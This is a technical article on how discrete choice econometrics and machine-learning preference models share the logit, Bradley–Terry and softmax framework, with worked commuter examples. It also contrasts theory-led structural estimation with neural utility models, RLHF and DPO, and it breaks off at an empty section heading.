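# Discrete choice econometrics and machine-learning preference models: what each has taken from the other

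## The logit model and the two fields that use it

Discrete choice models are statistical models of how people pick one option from a limited set, such as the car or the bus, one brand of coffee out of twelve, or the better of two answers from a chatbot. The most common, the logit, gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Economists have used it since the early 1970s, when Daniel McFadden began applying it to how people travel, work that later won him a Nobel prize. Machine-learning researchers use the same formula, often under other names, to teach language models which responses people prefer.

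The logit formula is older than its use in either field. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people compare things using noisy inner values. Ernst Zermelo wrote down the two-option version of the logit in 1929 to rate players in a tournament, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Duncan Luce, another psychologist, derived the general version from an axiom about choice in 1959.

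Both fields use the logit formula but disagree about what else a model needs. Many choice modellers think a model must start from a theory of behaviour, because the theory gives the estimates their meaning. Others in that field would let a neural network learn the scores and drop much of the theory. Engineers who train language models mostly fit one plain logit to comparisons pooled from many raters, and consider that enough.

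### From random utility to a formula

The logit starts from the random utility model. A person who faces options 1 to $J$ gets from option $i$ the utility

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

and takes the option with the highest utility. The systematic part, $V_i$, depends on things the analyst can observe, such as price. The random part, $\varepsilon_i$, collects everything the analyst does not see.

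A hypothetical commuter can drive to work in 30 minutes for 9 dollars or take the bus in 50 minutes for 3 dollars. Let $V = -0.10 \times \text{dollars} - 0.035 \times \text{minutes}$. Driving then scores −1.95 and the bus −2.05. If choices depended only on $V$, everybody with her options would drive. Some people take the bus because they like to read on the way or hate to park, and $\varepsilon$ represents reasons of that kind.

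The randomness can be interpreted in two ways. In Thurstone's interpretation, one person's tastes fluctuate, and she draws a new set of utilities each time she chooses. In the other, each person's tastes are fixed, and the randomness comes from the analyst sampling people from a varied population. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, pointed out that the two are formally equivalent, which let economists adopt the model and still assume that consumers are rational. But the equivalence also means that a choice probability of 0.7 may describe either one person who wavers or a population in which seven people in ten would always choose that option.

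The form of the choice probabilities depends on the distribution of $\varepsilon$. Thurstone assumed a normal distribution, which for two options gives the probit model. For three or more options, the probit probabilities have no convenient closed form, and in 1976 McFadden still considered them impractical to compute for more than four. The logit model instead gives each $\varepsilon_i$ an independent Gumbel distribution, which McFadden calls Weibull. Its cumulative distribution function is $\exp(-e^{-x})$, and its density is skewed to the right. In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire derives the choice probabilities from this assumption by reducing the comparison among many options to a comparison between two.

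He first replaces all the rivals of option $i$ with the best of them. The probability that every rival's utility falls below some level $x$ is a product of Gumbel probabilities, and the product collapses:

$$\prod_{j\neq i}\exp\!\left(-e^{-(x-V_j)}\right)=\exp\!\left(-e^{-(x-V^*)}\right),\qquad V^*=\ln\sum_{j\neq i}e^{V_j}.$$

The right-hand side is again a Gumbel distribution, shifted to $V^*$. So the whole field of rivals acts like one option with the score $V^*$. Next, the difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows the logistic distribution, so option $i$ beats this composite rival with probability $\sigma(V_i - V^*)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Writing that out gives

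$$P(i)=\frac{e^{V_i}}{e^{V_i}+e^{V^*}}=\frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{V_j}},$$

which economists call the multinomial logit and machine learners call the softmax. The commuter drives with probability 0.525. The argument also runs backwards: McFadden showed that if the errors are independent and share one distribution, only the Gumbel produces this formula.

With two options, A and B, the formula shrinks to

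$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma(V_A-V_B),$$

and this is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives A a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. In language-model training, A and B are two responses to the same prompt. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the usual reward model (the network that scores responses) in just this way: the rater perceives a reward plus Gumbel noise and prefers the response with the larger sum. Rankings need no new idea. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a logit choice of the best option, then a logit choice among those that remain, and so on down.

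An analyst fits any of these models by finding the scores, or the coefficients that determine them, that make the recorded choices most probable.

### Only differences count, and scale is a convention

Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^5$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the other scores. Analysts either set one option's score to zero and measure the rest against it, or make all the scores sum to zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about reward models, where the data identify only relative rewards.

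The scale of utility also can't be determined from choices. If every $V$ and every random part doubles, each person still picks the same option, so the choice data stay the same. If the Gumbel errors have scale $s$, the choice probabilities are the softmax of $V/s$, so only that ratio can be estimated. Analysts set $s=1$ by convention, which gives $\varepsilon$ a variance of $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

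Every logit coefficient is thus measured relative to the noise, which affects comparisons between studies. If one survey yields a cost coefficient of −0.10 and another −0.05, the second group may care half as much about money. Or it may care just as much, while the unobserved influences on its choices vary twice as widely. When the noise differs from person to person, the analyst can set only one person's scale to one and must estimate everyone else's relative to it (Betancourt 2026, *Discrete Choice Modeling*).

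### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Divide one logit probability by another and the sum in the denominator disappears:

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)}=e^{V_i-V_j}.$$

In the logit model, the odds between two options depend only on those two options. This property, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), is the axiom from which Luce started. Betancourt shows that, under IIA, the probabilities for a full set of options determine those for any subset, so an analyst can remove an option without fitting a new model and can pool data from people who saw different sets of options.

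It also gives implausible answers when two options are nearly identical. Suppose half the commuters in a town drive and half ride a blue bus. The bus company then adds red buses that offer exactly the same trip. Nobody cares about the colour, so the red and blue buses have equal scores, and the odds between them are one to one. Under IIA, the odds of car against blue bus must also stay at one to one, so each of the three options must have a probability of one third. Intuitively, though, the drivers would keep driving and the bus riders would split between the two colours.

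| | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the red bus | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| After, by the logit | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After, by common sense | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A planner who trusted the logit here would expect a third of drivers to switch to the bus just because some buses were painted a different color. Betancourt rightly notes that if the extra buses shortened the wait, some drivers really would switch, and the logit's prediction would be less unreasonable. The problem arises when the new option offers travelers nothing new.

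The mistake comes from assuming that the random parts are independent. A woman who rides the blue bus because she hates parking has the same reason to ride the red one, so her two $\varepsilon$s should be nearly equal. The logit draws them separately, which gives the bus a second chance to have the highest total score. In the derivation above, two buses with the same score $V$ have a composite score of $V+\ln 2$, an increase of about 0.69 due only to duplication.

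The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960. McFadden retold it with two bicycles and a pony, and drew a wider conclusion. If people are evenly divided in every pairwise choice, but half choose the pony and a quarter choose each bicycle when all three are available, no model that works from one average score per option can produce those shares, whatever function turns the scores into probabilities. In all such models, if the pony is chosen more often than the first bicycle when all three are available, it must also do better against the second bicycle than the first bicycle does. But people are evenly divided in both of those pairwise choices. Replacing Gumbel errors with independent normal ones therefore does not solve the problem; the model has to account for which options resemble each other. The axiom also remains important in machine learning. *Machine Learning from Human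 Preferences* (2025), a Stanford textbook by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo, makes IIA a central theme of its first chapter and gives differences between people as the main reason it fails.

### Nests and varied tastes

The nested logit groups similar options into nests and lets the options in a nest share part of their random utility. For the buses, Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, obtains $P(\text{car})=1/(1+2^{\lambda})$, where $\lambda$ is a ratio of two scales and lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$ the buses share none of their random utility, and the car's probability is 1/3, as in the logit. At $\lambda=0.5$ it is 0.41. As $\lambda$ approaches 0 the buses come to share all of it, and the car's probability approaches 1/2. The analyst estimates $\lambda$ from data but decides beforehand which options belong together, and in the basic model each option belongs to exactly one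 nest.

The mixed logit, also called the random-coefficients logit, lets tastes differ between people. If $x_i$ lists the attributes of option $i$ and $\beta$ a person's taste for each attribute, then

$$P(i)=\int \frac{e^{\beta\cdot x_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{\beta\cdot x_j}}\;g(\beta)\,d\beta,$$

where $g$ describes how tastes vary across the population. Say that half the commuters favour the car by 5 units of utility and half favour the bus by 5. Each of them obeys IIA, but when the red bus arrives the car's overall share only slips from 50 percent to 49.5. McFadden wrote down this integral in 1976 and left it as an open question whether a practical $g$ existed. By 2000 he and Kenneth Train had shown that a mixed logit with a flexible enough $g$ can come close to any random utility model, a result on which later work, as *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant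 Neural Networks* (2026) recounts, still builds.

### What a minute is worth

Economists seldom stop at probabilities. They want to know what people would give up to get something, and the ratio of two coefficients answers that. In the commuter's utility a minute costs 0.035 and a dollar costs 0.10, so

$$\text{value of time}=\frac{-0.035}{-0.10}=0.35 \text{ dollars a minute, or } 21 \text{ dollars an hour.}$$

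If a trip takes one minute longer but costs 35 cents less, $V$ and every choice probability stay the same, so her willingness to pay is 35 cents per minute saved. Driving saves her 20 minutes, worth 7 dollars to her, and costs 6 dollars more. The remaining dollar is worth 0.10 units of utility, the gap between −1.95 and −2.05, so she is nearly indifferent between her two options.

The scale problem doesn't affect this ratio, since more noise shrinks both coefficients by the same factor. That is one reason economists like to report money values, which can be compared between studies with different amounts of noise.

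The invented figure is typical of the values governments use. A comparison for 2026 by Caltrans, the California transport department, lists the federal value as $21.80 per person-hour for local personal travel and $28.20 for travel between cities. Caltrans's own benefit–cost model uses $16.45 for transit passengers. Guidance from the US Department of Transportation sets such values as a percentage of hourly income. Governments multiply these values by millions of hours to decide which roads and railways to build, so an error in the ratio of two logit coefficients can change which projects go ahead.

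### One formula, two vocabularies

*Choice modelling in the age of machine learning* (van Cranenburgh, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists terms from the two fields that mean the same thing, to help choice modellers read the machine-learning literature. The last two rows come from *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo's Stanford course slides.

| Machine learning | Econometrics | What it is |
|---|---|---|
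| Softmax function | Multinomial logit | Turns scores into choice probabilities |
| Sigmoid function | Binary logit | The same for two options |
| Log loss | Log-likelihood | Logarithm of the probability given to the option people chose; the loss carries a minus sign |
| Feature, input | Attribute, covariate | A measured property of an option or a person |
| Weight | Parameter | A number fitted to the data |
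| Training | Estimation | The search for those numbers |
| Intercept | Alternative-specific constant | The part of an option's score that no attribute explains |
| Accuracy | Hit rate | Share of choices the model gets right |
| Reward | Utility | The score |
| Plackett–Luce model | Rank-ordered or exploded logit | The logit applied to rankings |

Some terms are common in one field and rare in the other. Economists worry constantly about endogeneity, which arises when an attribute is correlated with the unobserved part of utility. For example, restaurants with excellent cooking charge more, so a model that omits cooking quality will understate how much diners mind high prices. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues found few explicit references to endogeneity in machine learning, although work there on bias and fairness addresses the same problem. Other terms appear in both fields with different meanings.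 Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that econometricians use "model" to mean a set of restrictions that data could refute, while reinforcement learning researchers use it to mean a simulator.

### Two aims

Rawat attributes the difference in vocabulary to a difference in purpose. He describes economics as an "inference culture", whose task is to understand the world, and reinforcement learning as a "control culture", whose task is to act in it.

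An economist wants a $V$ that still holds when circumstances change. Suppose the city opens a bus lane and the commuter's bus trip falls from 50 minutes to 40. The bus now scores −1.70, and her probability of driving drops from 0.52 to 0.44. Nobody has observed her choosing under these conditions, so the forecast depends entirely on −0.035 being her real distaste for a minute of travel. This is why, as van Cranenburgh and colleagues explain, choice modellers read coefficients as marginal utilities and admit that the reading holds only if the theory behind the model is right. The same coefficient is used to value the lane. At 35 cents a minute, saving ten minutes is worth 3.50 dollars a trip to somebody who already rode the bus. Economists call such gains and losses changes in welfare.

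The typical machine-learning researcher, by contrast, treats the process that generates choices as complicated and partly unknowable, and so fits a flexible model and checks how well it predicts new data. This approach often fits better, but, as *Amortized Inference* explains, the most flexible models make it difficult or impossible to draw reliable conclusions about welfare, willingness to pay or substitution between options.

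Language-model training adds a second round of training, which uses the fitted score as a stand-in objective and pushes the language model to produce responses that score highly. This makes the contrast between the fields less clear, because the language model moves towards responses that no rater ever compared. Those responses are as new to the reward model as the bus lane is to the commuter.

McFadden ran an early test of logit forecasting on the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART), which was under construction around San Francisco in the early 1970s. His team surveyed commuters before it opened, used logit models to forecast its share of work trips, and interviewed the same people again once trains were running. He later reported in Access Magazine that the official forecast had been about 15 percent of work trips and his own 6.3 percent; in 1975 BART carried 6.2 percent. He also conceded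 that his team had been, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons", because they had overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would ride the bus once BART existed. The overall forecast was accurate despite these errors, but a planner who used the same models to decide how much parking a station needed would have built too little.

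## The econometricians' case for putting theory first

Before BART opened, McFadden forecast how many commuters would take it. Economists who want theory to come first usually have this kind of problem in mind, where they must predict choices under conditions that appear in no data.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of car taxes in Denmark. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past sales can't show what a much lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated consumers' preferences from their choices under the existing tax, then simulated the car market under other rates. They found that by lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol, Denmark could collect more revenue, emit less carbon dioxide, and make most citizens better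 off. Economists call this approach structural because it tries to recover the preferences behind people's choices.

Like the bus-lane forecast, the simulation works only if people's preferences stay the same when conditions change. Theory gives a reason to expect this. If people weigh the price of a car against its other attributes, a tax changes the price but not how people weigh it.

### Checks that theory makes possible

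Choice modellers who accept the theory, and so read coefficients as marginal utilities, can check their estimates against common sense. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues explain that theory leads modellers to expect that a higher cost lowers utility and that the value of travel time is close to the average wage. If the commuter's coefficients implied that she would pay to sit in traffic, a modeller would distrust them even if the model fitted well. Modellers sometimes prefer a worse-fitting model, such as one with three types of traveller instead of five, because its coefficients make more behavioural sense.

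Econometricians also insist on identification, which most neural networks lack. In many networks, an analyst can double the weights that lead into a unit, halve the weights that lead out of it, and get exactly the same predictions. The analyst can't interpret such weights as marginal utilities, because other weights would fit equally well, and can't compute ordinary standard errors for them. A standard error depends on how quickly the fit worsens as a parameter moves away from its estimate, and here some parameters can move without changing the fit. Without standard errors, a modeller can't test whether travellers mind a minute of waiting more than a minute of riding.

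The problem is more serious when today's choice has later consequences. Take a hypothetical driver who decides each year whether to have her car serviced. Servicing lowers her utility by 1 unit now and saves her 2 units of trouble later, so its net value is 1 and the logit gives it a probability of 0.73. An analyst who knew only her choices could treat the logarithm of each choice probability as her reward. This would fit her behaviour perfectly but imply that she enjoys taking her car to the garage. Now suppose the manufacturer promises to deal with every breakdown at no cost or trouble to her. The later saving disappears, so servicing has a net value of −1 and its probability drops to 0.27, but the analyst's reward still gives 0.73.

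Rawat and Rust show that a reward equal to the logarithm of the choice probabilities always fits those probabilities perfectly. To choose among the many rewards that fit, economists add an assumption, often that the payoff from one option in each situation is already known. If that assumption is wrong, the forecast can be wrong even though the reward fits perfectly. Some forecasts are the same whichever of these rewards the analyst picks, but in general they depend on the economist's theory as well as the data.

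Machine-learning researchers have run into the same problem in robotics. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues on a simulated four-legged "ant". One method learned to imitate demonstrations without separating the reward from the mechanics of the ant's body, and the ant failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. A second method did separate them, and that ant learned to crawl. The theoretical guarantee for the second method requires an environment without chance events and a reward that does not depend on the action taken, which rules out most economic applications.

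### How good the forecasts are

The argument that theory supports forecasts in new conditions is better developed than the evidence for it. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues found few studies that compared old transport forecasts with what happened, though the general impression was that the forecasts had been fairly accurate. They also knew of no study that had used machine learning to forecast demand for a new road or railway, or demand more than ten years ahead. The closest was a one-year-ahead forecast of public transport use in the Paris business district, over a period when travel behaviour changed little. As of 2021, the belief that machine learning does worse in new conditions rested mostly on theory.

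Since then, the most impressive evidence for flexible models has come from Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred drivers' route preferences by fitting a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. According to Rawat and Rust, the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent worldwide. Google could make these recommendations without interpreting the coefficients one by one, which no economist could do. But the system recommends routes to people much like those whose trips it was fitted to, so its success is weak evidence about how drivers would respond to, say, a city's first toll.

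Theory also helps when data are scarce. Choice modellers often run stated choice experiments, in which people choose among hypothetical options, because the options can include products that do not exist yet. A logit with a few coefficients needs only a modest number of respondents. For a simple neural network, van Cranenburgh and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 50 observations per weight, so a small network with 200 weights would need 10,000 choices.

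### What choice modellers get wrong about machine learning

The same authors think their own field has been too suspicious of machine learning. They describe two common misconceptions. One is that machine-learning models are useful for prediction but not for learning about behaviour. The other is that they usually overfit, meaning that they fit chance patterns in one sample.

Their review of 28 studies that applied machine learning to choices gives some reason to doubt the first. About half went beyond comparing predictive performance, and some checked whether a network's value of time was similar to a conventional model's. As for overfitting, machine-learning researchers routinely test a model on data kept out of training, and choice modellers mostly do not. In a survey of recent studies of travel behaviour, 92 percent reported how well the model fitted the data used to estimate it, but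 only 18 percent reported any test on other data.

Theory also leaves much to the modeller's judgement. It may require that cost lowers utility, but it rarely settles whether the effect is linear or varies with income. Modellers try a series of specifications and keep the one they find most appropriate, a process van Cranenburgh and colleagues call ad hoc. They add that choice models can't handle images well and that modellers have made little progress in representing how people influence one another.

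Most of the comparisons in the review found that machine learning predicted better, but most of them tested it against the plain logit. The mixed logit usually fits much better, so the size of the real gain was unclear. In 2021 the authors knew of no large transport model that had replaced its theory-based model of how people choose to travel with a machine-learning one, and they did not expect a replacement in the short term.

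Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2020), in *Machine learning and structural econometrics*, expected machine learning to widen the range of questions that structural work can answer. They also wanted economists to drop the assumption that people are perfectly rational, as machine learning does. For "the foreseeable future", however, they did not expect machine learning to replace "the essential role of human creativity and knowledge" in building models, above all for predicting the effects of changes that have not happened. They based this prediction on the methods of 2020.

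### The case against reading a reward as welfare

Rawat, an economist at Georgetown University, applies the argument to language models. He accepts that RLHF can produce useful systems but denies that maximizing a learned reward is the same as making people better off.

Comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so many reward functions fit them equally well. The reward also depends on how the developer pooled the raters. Suppose six raters in ten prefer short answers and four prefer long ones, all equally strongly. The fitted reward will favour short answers, but a different group of raters could reverse that preference without anybody changing their mind. The data also cover only the responses that raters compared. If all of those had between 100 and 300 words, the reward model would still score a 2,000-word answer, but the score would not be based on any rater's judgement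 of an answer that long. To limit this problem, RLHF normally includes a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting behaviour, where the scores are more reliable.

Rawat also points out that the way developers collect feedback affects which preferences they find. Raters may be careless or have a reason to misreport. When another AI system labels the comparisons, the preferences no longer come from a sample of people.

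*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) states the pooling problem in welfare terms, by asking how total welfare changes when a developer gives slightly more weight to one source of training data. Under RLHF these effects average to zero across sources, but the effect of a single source can be positive or negative. Two equally large sources could have effects of +3 and −3, in which case shifting weight from the second to the first would raise total welfare. If the developer had chosen the weights that maximize total welfare, the effect would be zero for each source.

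### A simulated job search

Rawat tests what theory is worth with a simulated worker who is looking for a job. Offers differ in pay, from 20 to 125 thousand, and in amenities such as an easy commute, on a scale from 0 to 6. Jobs that pay well tend to have poor amenities. In each period the worker gets a utility of

$$u = 0.6\,\ln(\text{wage}) + 0.4\,(\text{amenities}).$$

The worker accepts or rejects each offer and later decides whether to stay or quit. The methods under test are not given this formula. Their input is pairs of randomly generated careers, each 15 periods long, and the worker's preferred career in each pair, drawn from a Bradley–Terry model.

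The first method assumes the correct formula and estimates only the weight on pay. The second fits a neural reward model with about 1,200 parameters. The third is a structural model that wrongly treats all jobs as having the same amenities. Each of these three then works out the best decisions from its estimated reward, using the known chances of offers and layoffs. DPO skips that step and fits the decisions directly to the comparisons. The table gives the value of each method's decisions as a share of the best possible, averaged over 30 runs, except in the last column, which comes from a single run with 5,000 comparisons.

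| Method | Share of best possible value | Comparisons needed | Situations with the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one-parameter model | 99.9% | 25 | 100% |
| Neural reward model | 99.9% | 5,000 | 96% |
| DPO | about 95% | 500, then no further gain | 57% |
| Model without amenities | 91% | more data do not help | 50% |

The economists can point to the first two rows, because knowing the right formula helped as much as having 200 times the data. The machine learners can point to the second and last rows, because the network learned without any theory, while the wrong theory caused lasting errors. The lecture slides *Preferences and How to Learn Them* note that fitting a misspecified model gives only the member of its family closest to the observed choices, and more data can't get it any closer.

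The percentages understate the losses. In the simulation, a worker who turned down every offer and lived on unemployment benefit would still get about 54 percent of the best possible value. The model without amenities achieves only about 80 percent of the possible gain over that baseline. Across the range of jobs on offer, amenities can change utility by 2.4 units, while pay can change it by only 1.1, so this model leaves out the attribute that matters more.

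The simulation gives the first method an advantage by starting it with the exact formula that produced the data. Nobody has a formula with one unknown number for what makes a good answer to an arbitrary question, so for language models the realistic comparison is between a flexible network and a theory that is at least partly wrong. The simulation is also easy for the network because there are only 112 possible situations and one worker with fixed tastes supplies all the preferences, so 5,000 comparisons are enough to cover the situations and raters never disagree.

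The result for DPO is harder to apply to chatbots. Rawat attributes DPO's plateau partly to the random careers, which seldom include the better jobs, and partly to DPO not being given the probabilities of offers and layoffs. Poor coverage is also a concern for language models. But generating text involves no chance events like layoffs, because each new word is just added to the text, so DPO loses less in language models by skipping the planning step.

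### Other objections from economics, and some replies

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, objects to building preferences into training at all. Suppose a medical model can separate patients with a 10 percent chance of an illness from patients with a 40 percent chance. A hospital that considers a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm should treat everyone above 1/(1+4), or 20 percent. It could train the model to predict accurate probabilities and apply the 20 percent rule afterwards, or it could build the four-to-one ratio into the training. Both give the same decisions in theory, but in practice training also includes penalties on complexity, which pull the scores towards the middle and can make the two groups almost indistinguishable, so that no rule applied afterwards can separate them.

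Gans treats RLHF as a case of the same choice. If people's objective is stable and the reward captures it, RLHF improves welfare. If objectives differ or change, training towards one fixed reward makes the model less able to serve the others, which he calls a "capability tax". He shows that a condition this result depends on can fail under some common ways of weighting errors. He also allows that building preferences in can be better when people find it hard to work with probabilities, which probably applies to much chatbot use.

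*Preferences and How to Learn Them* points out that RLHF trains a model to maximize its average reward, which assumes that the average is what people care about. Suppose one model always gives a mediocre answer, scored 1, while another gives an excellent answer, scored 2, 90% of the time and a terrible one, scored −4, the other 10%. The second has the higher average, 1.4, but many users would prefer the first. Comparisons between single answers can't show which model users would prefer, because they measure how consistently raters prefer one answer to another, not what risks they would accept to get it. The slides suggest asking raters to compare samples of answers from each model, and their author knew of no language-model experiment that had done so.

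Some machine-learning research addresses the econometricians' complaint about missing standard errors. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, develop statistically valid inference for rewards learned by flexible methods. Their work does not remove the need for an identifying assumption, because a standard error is of little use if the data can't distinguish the reward from the alternatives.

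Other researchers use economic theory to design training signals rather than to describe people's preferences. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) reshapes rewards using the Inada conditions, a standard assumption in economics that an extra unit of a good is worth a great deal to someone who has almost none and very little to someone who has plenty. The reshaped rewards need not match any rater's actual utility.

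In *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, Farrell, Liang and Misra (2020) argue that analysts can have both theory and flexibility. They start from a standard economic model and use a neural network to supply its parameters, so a price coefficient keeps its usual meaning but can differ between kinds of people.

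## Letting a neural network learn the utility function

In a conventional choice model, the analyst writes a formula for $V$ to settle what economic theory leaves open, such as whether a nurse on night shifts minds a long wait more than a student does. Researchers who would rather have a neural network learn $V$ argue that such formulas are often wrong, and that a wrong formula spoils the estimates economists build their models to get. Farrell, Liang and Misra want to use a neural network for the parts of the model that theory leaves open.

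### What a wrong formula does

Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, simulated 14,000 choices between two ways to travel. How much each simulated person minded a minute of travel depended on her income, whether she worked full time, whether her hours were flexible, and combinations of these. The researchers then fitted logits that left out some of the combinations, as a real analyst easily might. On average the coefficients were wrong by 52 to 63 percent, and the estimates of how strongly people react to a longer trip were off by about 55 percent. The logits predicted 72 percent of new choices correctly, against 79 percent for the formula that generated the data.

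A mixed logit, which many economists would use here because it lets tastes vary at random between people, left the coefficients about as wrong as before. The fitted model also contained random variation in tastes, although the simulation had none. A planner who believed it would conclude that commuters differ for no visible reason, when their incomes and jobs explained every difference.

Values of time were less distorted, and even the wrong logits came within about 10 percent of the simulated people's true values. A simulation in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning* (Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi, 2018) suggests why. Two variables affected utility only through their product, but the analyst's logit included them separately. One of its main coefficients was off by 27 percent on average, while the ratio of two coefficients was off by only 15.5 percent, not much more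 than the 11 percent for a logit with the true formula. The missing product was unrelated to the other variables, so it acted like extra noise, which shrinks every coefficient by about the same factor. In Han's simulation, the missing terms changed how much people minded each extra minute, so the error affected the ratio too. A wrong formula can therefore bias coefficients and forecasts quite generally, but it biases willingness to pay mainly when the analyst misjudges which people care more about time or money.

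### A full network, read through its slopes

The most radical design drops the formula altogether. Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, feed every variable into one deep network: the cost and duration of each option, along with the traveller's age, income and so on. If $x$ is the full list, the utility of option $k$ is

$$V_k = g^k_m\big(g_{m-1}(\cdots g_1(x))\big),\qquad g_l(x)=\max(0,\;W_l x+b_l).$$

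Each layer $g_l$ takes weighted sums of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. The last layer outputs one score per option, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Gumbel errors give a softmax whatever the formula for $V$, so Wang and colleagues can still treat the scores as utilities. A plain logit is the same network with no hidden layers.

The individual weights mean nothing, but the function as a whole has slopes, and these give a value of time. Make one person's drive a minute longer and see how far her probability of driving falls, then do the same with a dollar of cost:

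$$\text{value of time}=\frac{\partial P_k/\partial\,\text{time}_k}{\partial P_k/\partial\,\text{cost}_k}.$$

The value of time is the slope of the choice probability with respect to travel time divided by its slope with respect to cost. In a plain logit, each slope is the coefficient times $P_k(1-P_k)$, which cancels and leaves the usual ratio of coefficients. In a neural network, the ratio differs from person to person without the analyst having to specify how tastes vary.

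Wang and colleagues trained neural networks on 5,050 of the 8,418 usable choices from a 2017 survey in Singapore, in which 2,073 people chose among walking, public transport, ride-hailing, an autonomous vehicle and driving. They tried 100 random combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and the penalty on large weights, and kept the best, a network with five hidden layers. Its accuracy was 5 to 8 percentage points higher than that of a linear logit. It also predicted that 46.9 percent would drive, close to the true 44.5, while the logit predicted 68.6. The logit's 24-point error is suspicious because a logit with a constant for each option reproduces the shares in its own estimation data exactly, and the test data came from the same survey. The error suggests either a fault in the benchmark or shares that count only each person's most likely option.

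Under some other combinations of settings, the cost of driving had no effect on the probability of driving. Even the best design, trained 100 times on the same data with only the random starting weights changed, produced networks with similar accuracy but very different behaviour. A 1 percent increase in walking time cut the probability of walking by 5.3 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 6.9 across the runs.

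Single runs could also produce absurd results. In one, the probability of driving fell from 96.6 percent to 7.8 percent as the cost rose from 7 to 9 dollars. In another, people became more likely to drive once driving cost more than 25 dollars, where the survey had few observations. These problems were hardly visible in the two runs' predictive accuracy, which was 60.2 and 58.6 percent.

These irregularities do the most harm in ratios such as the value of time, which is the time slope divided by the cost slope. If a network's cost slope for some commuter is a tenth of what it should be, her value of time comes out ten times too high. If the slope has the wrong sign, her value of time is negative, implying that she would pay to arrive later. In one run the median value of time was 26.80 dollars an hour in the training data and 27.80 in the test data, but a sizeable share of people had negative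 values. Wang and colleagues found the median reassuring because it was close to the average American wage of 27.16 dollars, but this is a loose check because the survey was of people in Singapore.

Their remedy is to average the 100 curves. The mean curve falls most steeply between 5 and 20 dollars, as expected, but beyond 20 dollars the averaged model predicted that people would give up public transport as driving got more expensive. Han and colleagues object that a planner wants to know how a particular group would respond to a toll, which averages don't show. They would call a model interpretable only if it gives credible answers at that level.

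### Adding a learned term to the analyst's formula

Sifringer and colleagues keep a formula for the variables whose coefficients they want to read and give the rest to a network. Their L-MNL, or learning multinomial logit, has the utility

$$V_i=\beta\cdot x_i+r_i(q;\,w),$$

where $x_i$ might hold the time, cost and frequency of option $i$, and $q$ holds everything else, such as income, luggage and the purpose of the trip. The network $r_i$, with weights $w$, adds a learned bonus or penalty to each option. The researchers fit $\beta$ and $w$ together, and since $\beta$ belongs to an ordinary linear formula, they can compute standard errors for it.

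This works only if no variable appears in both parts. If cost is also an input to the network, the network can absorb some of its effect, and $\beta$ no longer measures the whole effect. In a simulation where both parts had the same variables, the average errors in two coefficients were 60 and 74 percent, and the error in their ratio was 460 percent. With separate inputs, the coefficient errors were 7 and 15 percent, almost as low as those of a logit with the true formula. Correlation between the two sets of inputs did little harm up to about 0.4, and the L-MNL still beat logits with the wrong formula up to about 0.8.

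The L-MNL's main test on real data used the Swissmetro survey, which nearly everyone in this literature uses. In 1998 researchers asked 1,192 Swiss travellers to choose nine times each among the train, the car and a proposed underground maglev train called the Swissmetro. On held-out choices, the L-MNL cut the average log loss from 0.80 for a standard logit to 0.61. A logit that included the same variables as the L-MNL, each as a separate term, reached 0.73, so about two thirds of the gain came from nonlinear effects and interactions that the network found, and a third from the additional variables.

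The paper gives the value of time as 0.52 for the logit and 0.94 for the L-MNL, but its coefficients show that these figures are the cost coefficient divided by the time coefficient. The usual ratio is the inverse, which falls from 1.93 francs a minute (about 116 an hour) for the logit to 1.06 (about 64 an hour) for the L-MNL.

Sifringer and colleagues also estimated models with the car and the train in one nest. Without the neural network, the logit had a $\lambda$ of about 0.70, which means that the two options shared some unobserved utility. As the network received more variables, $\lambda$ rose to 1 and the nest became unnecessary. In this survey at least, the two options seemed alike because the utility formula left out factors that affected both.

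On a much smaller Swiss survey, with 1,376 usable answers, an L-MNL predicted new choices better than the logit when the analyst's formula was detailed. When the formula included only time, cost and distance, and the network took the other variables, the model fitted chance patterns and predicted poorly.

Han and colleagues see this design as limited because the learned term shifts only the overall appeal of an option. A high income can make a commuter like the train more, but it can't change how much she minds each minute of the ride.

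### Learning people's tastes

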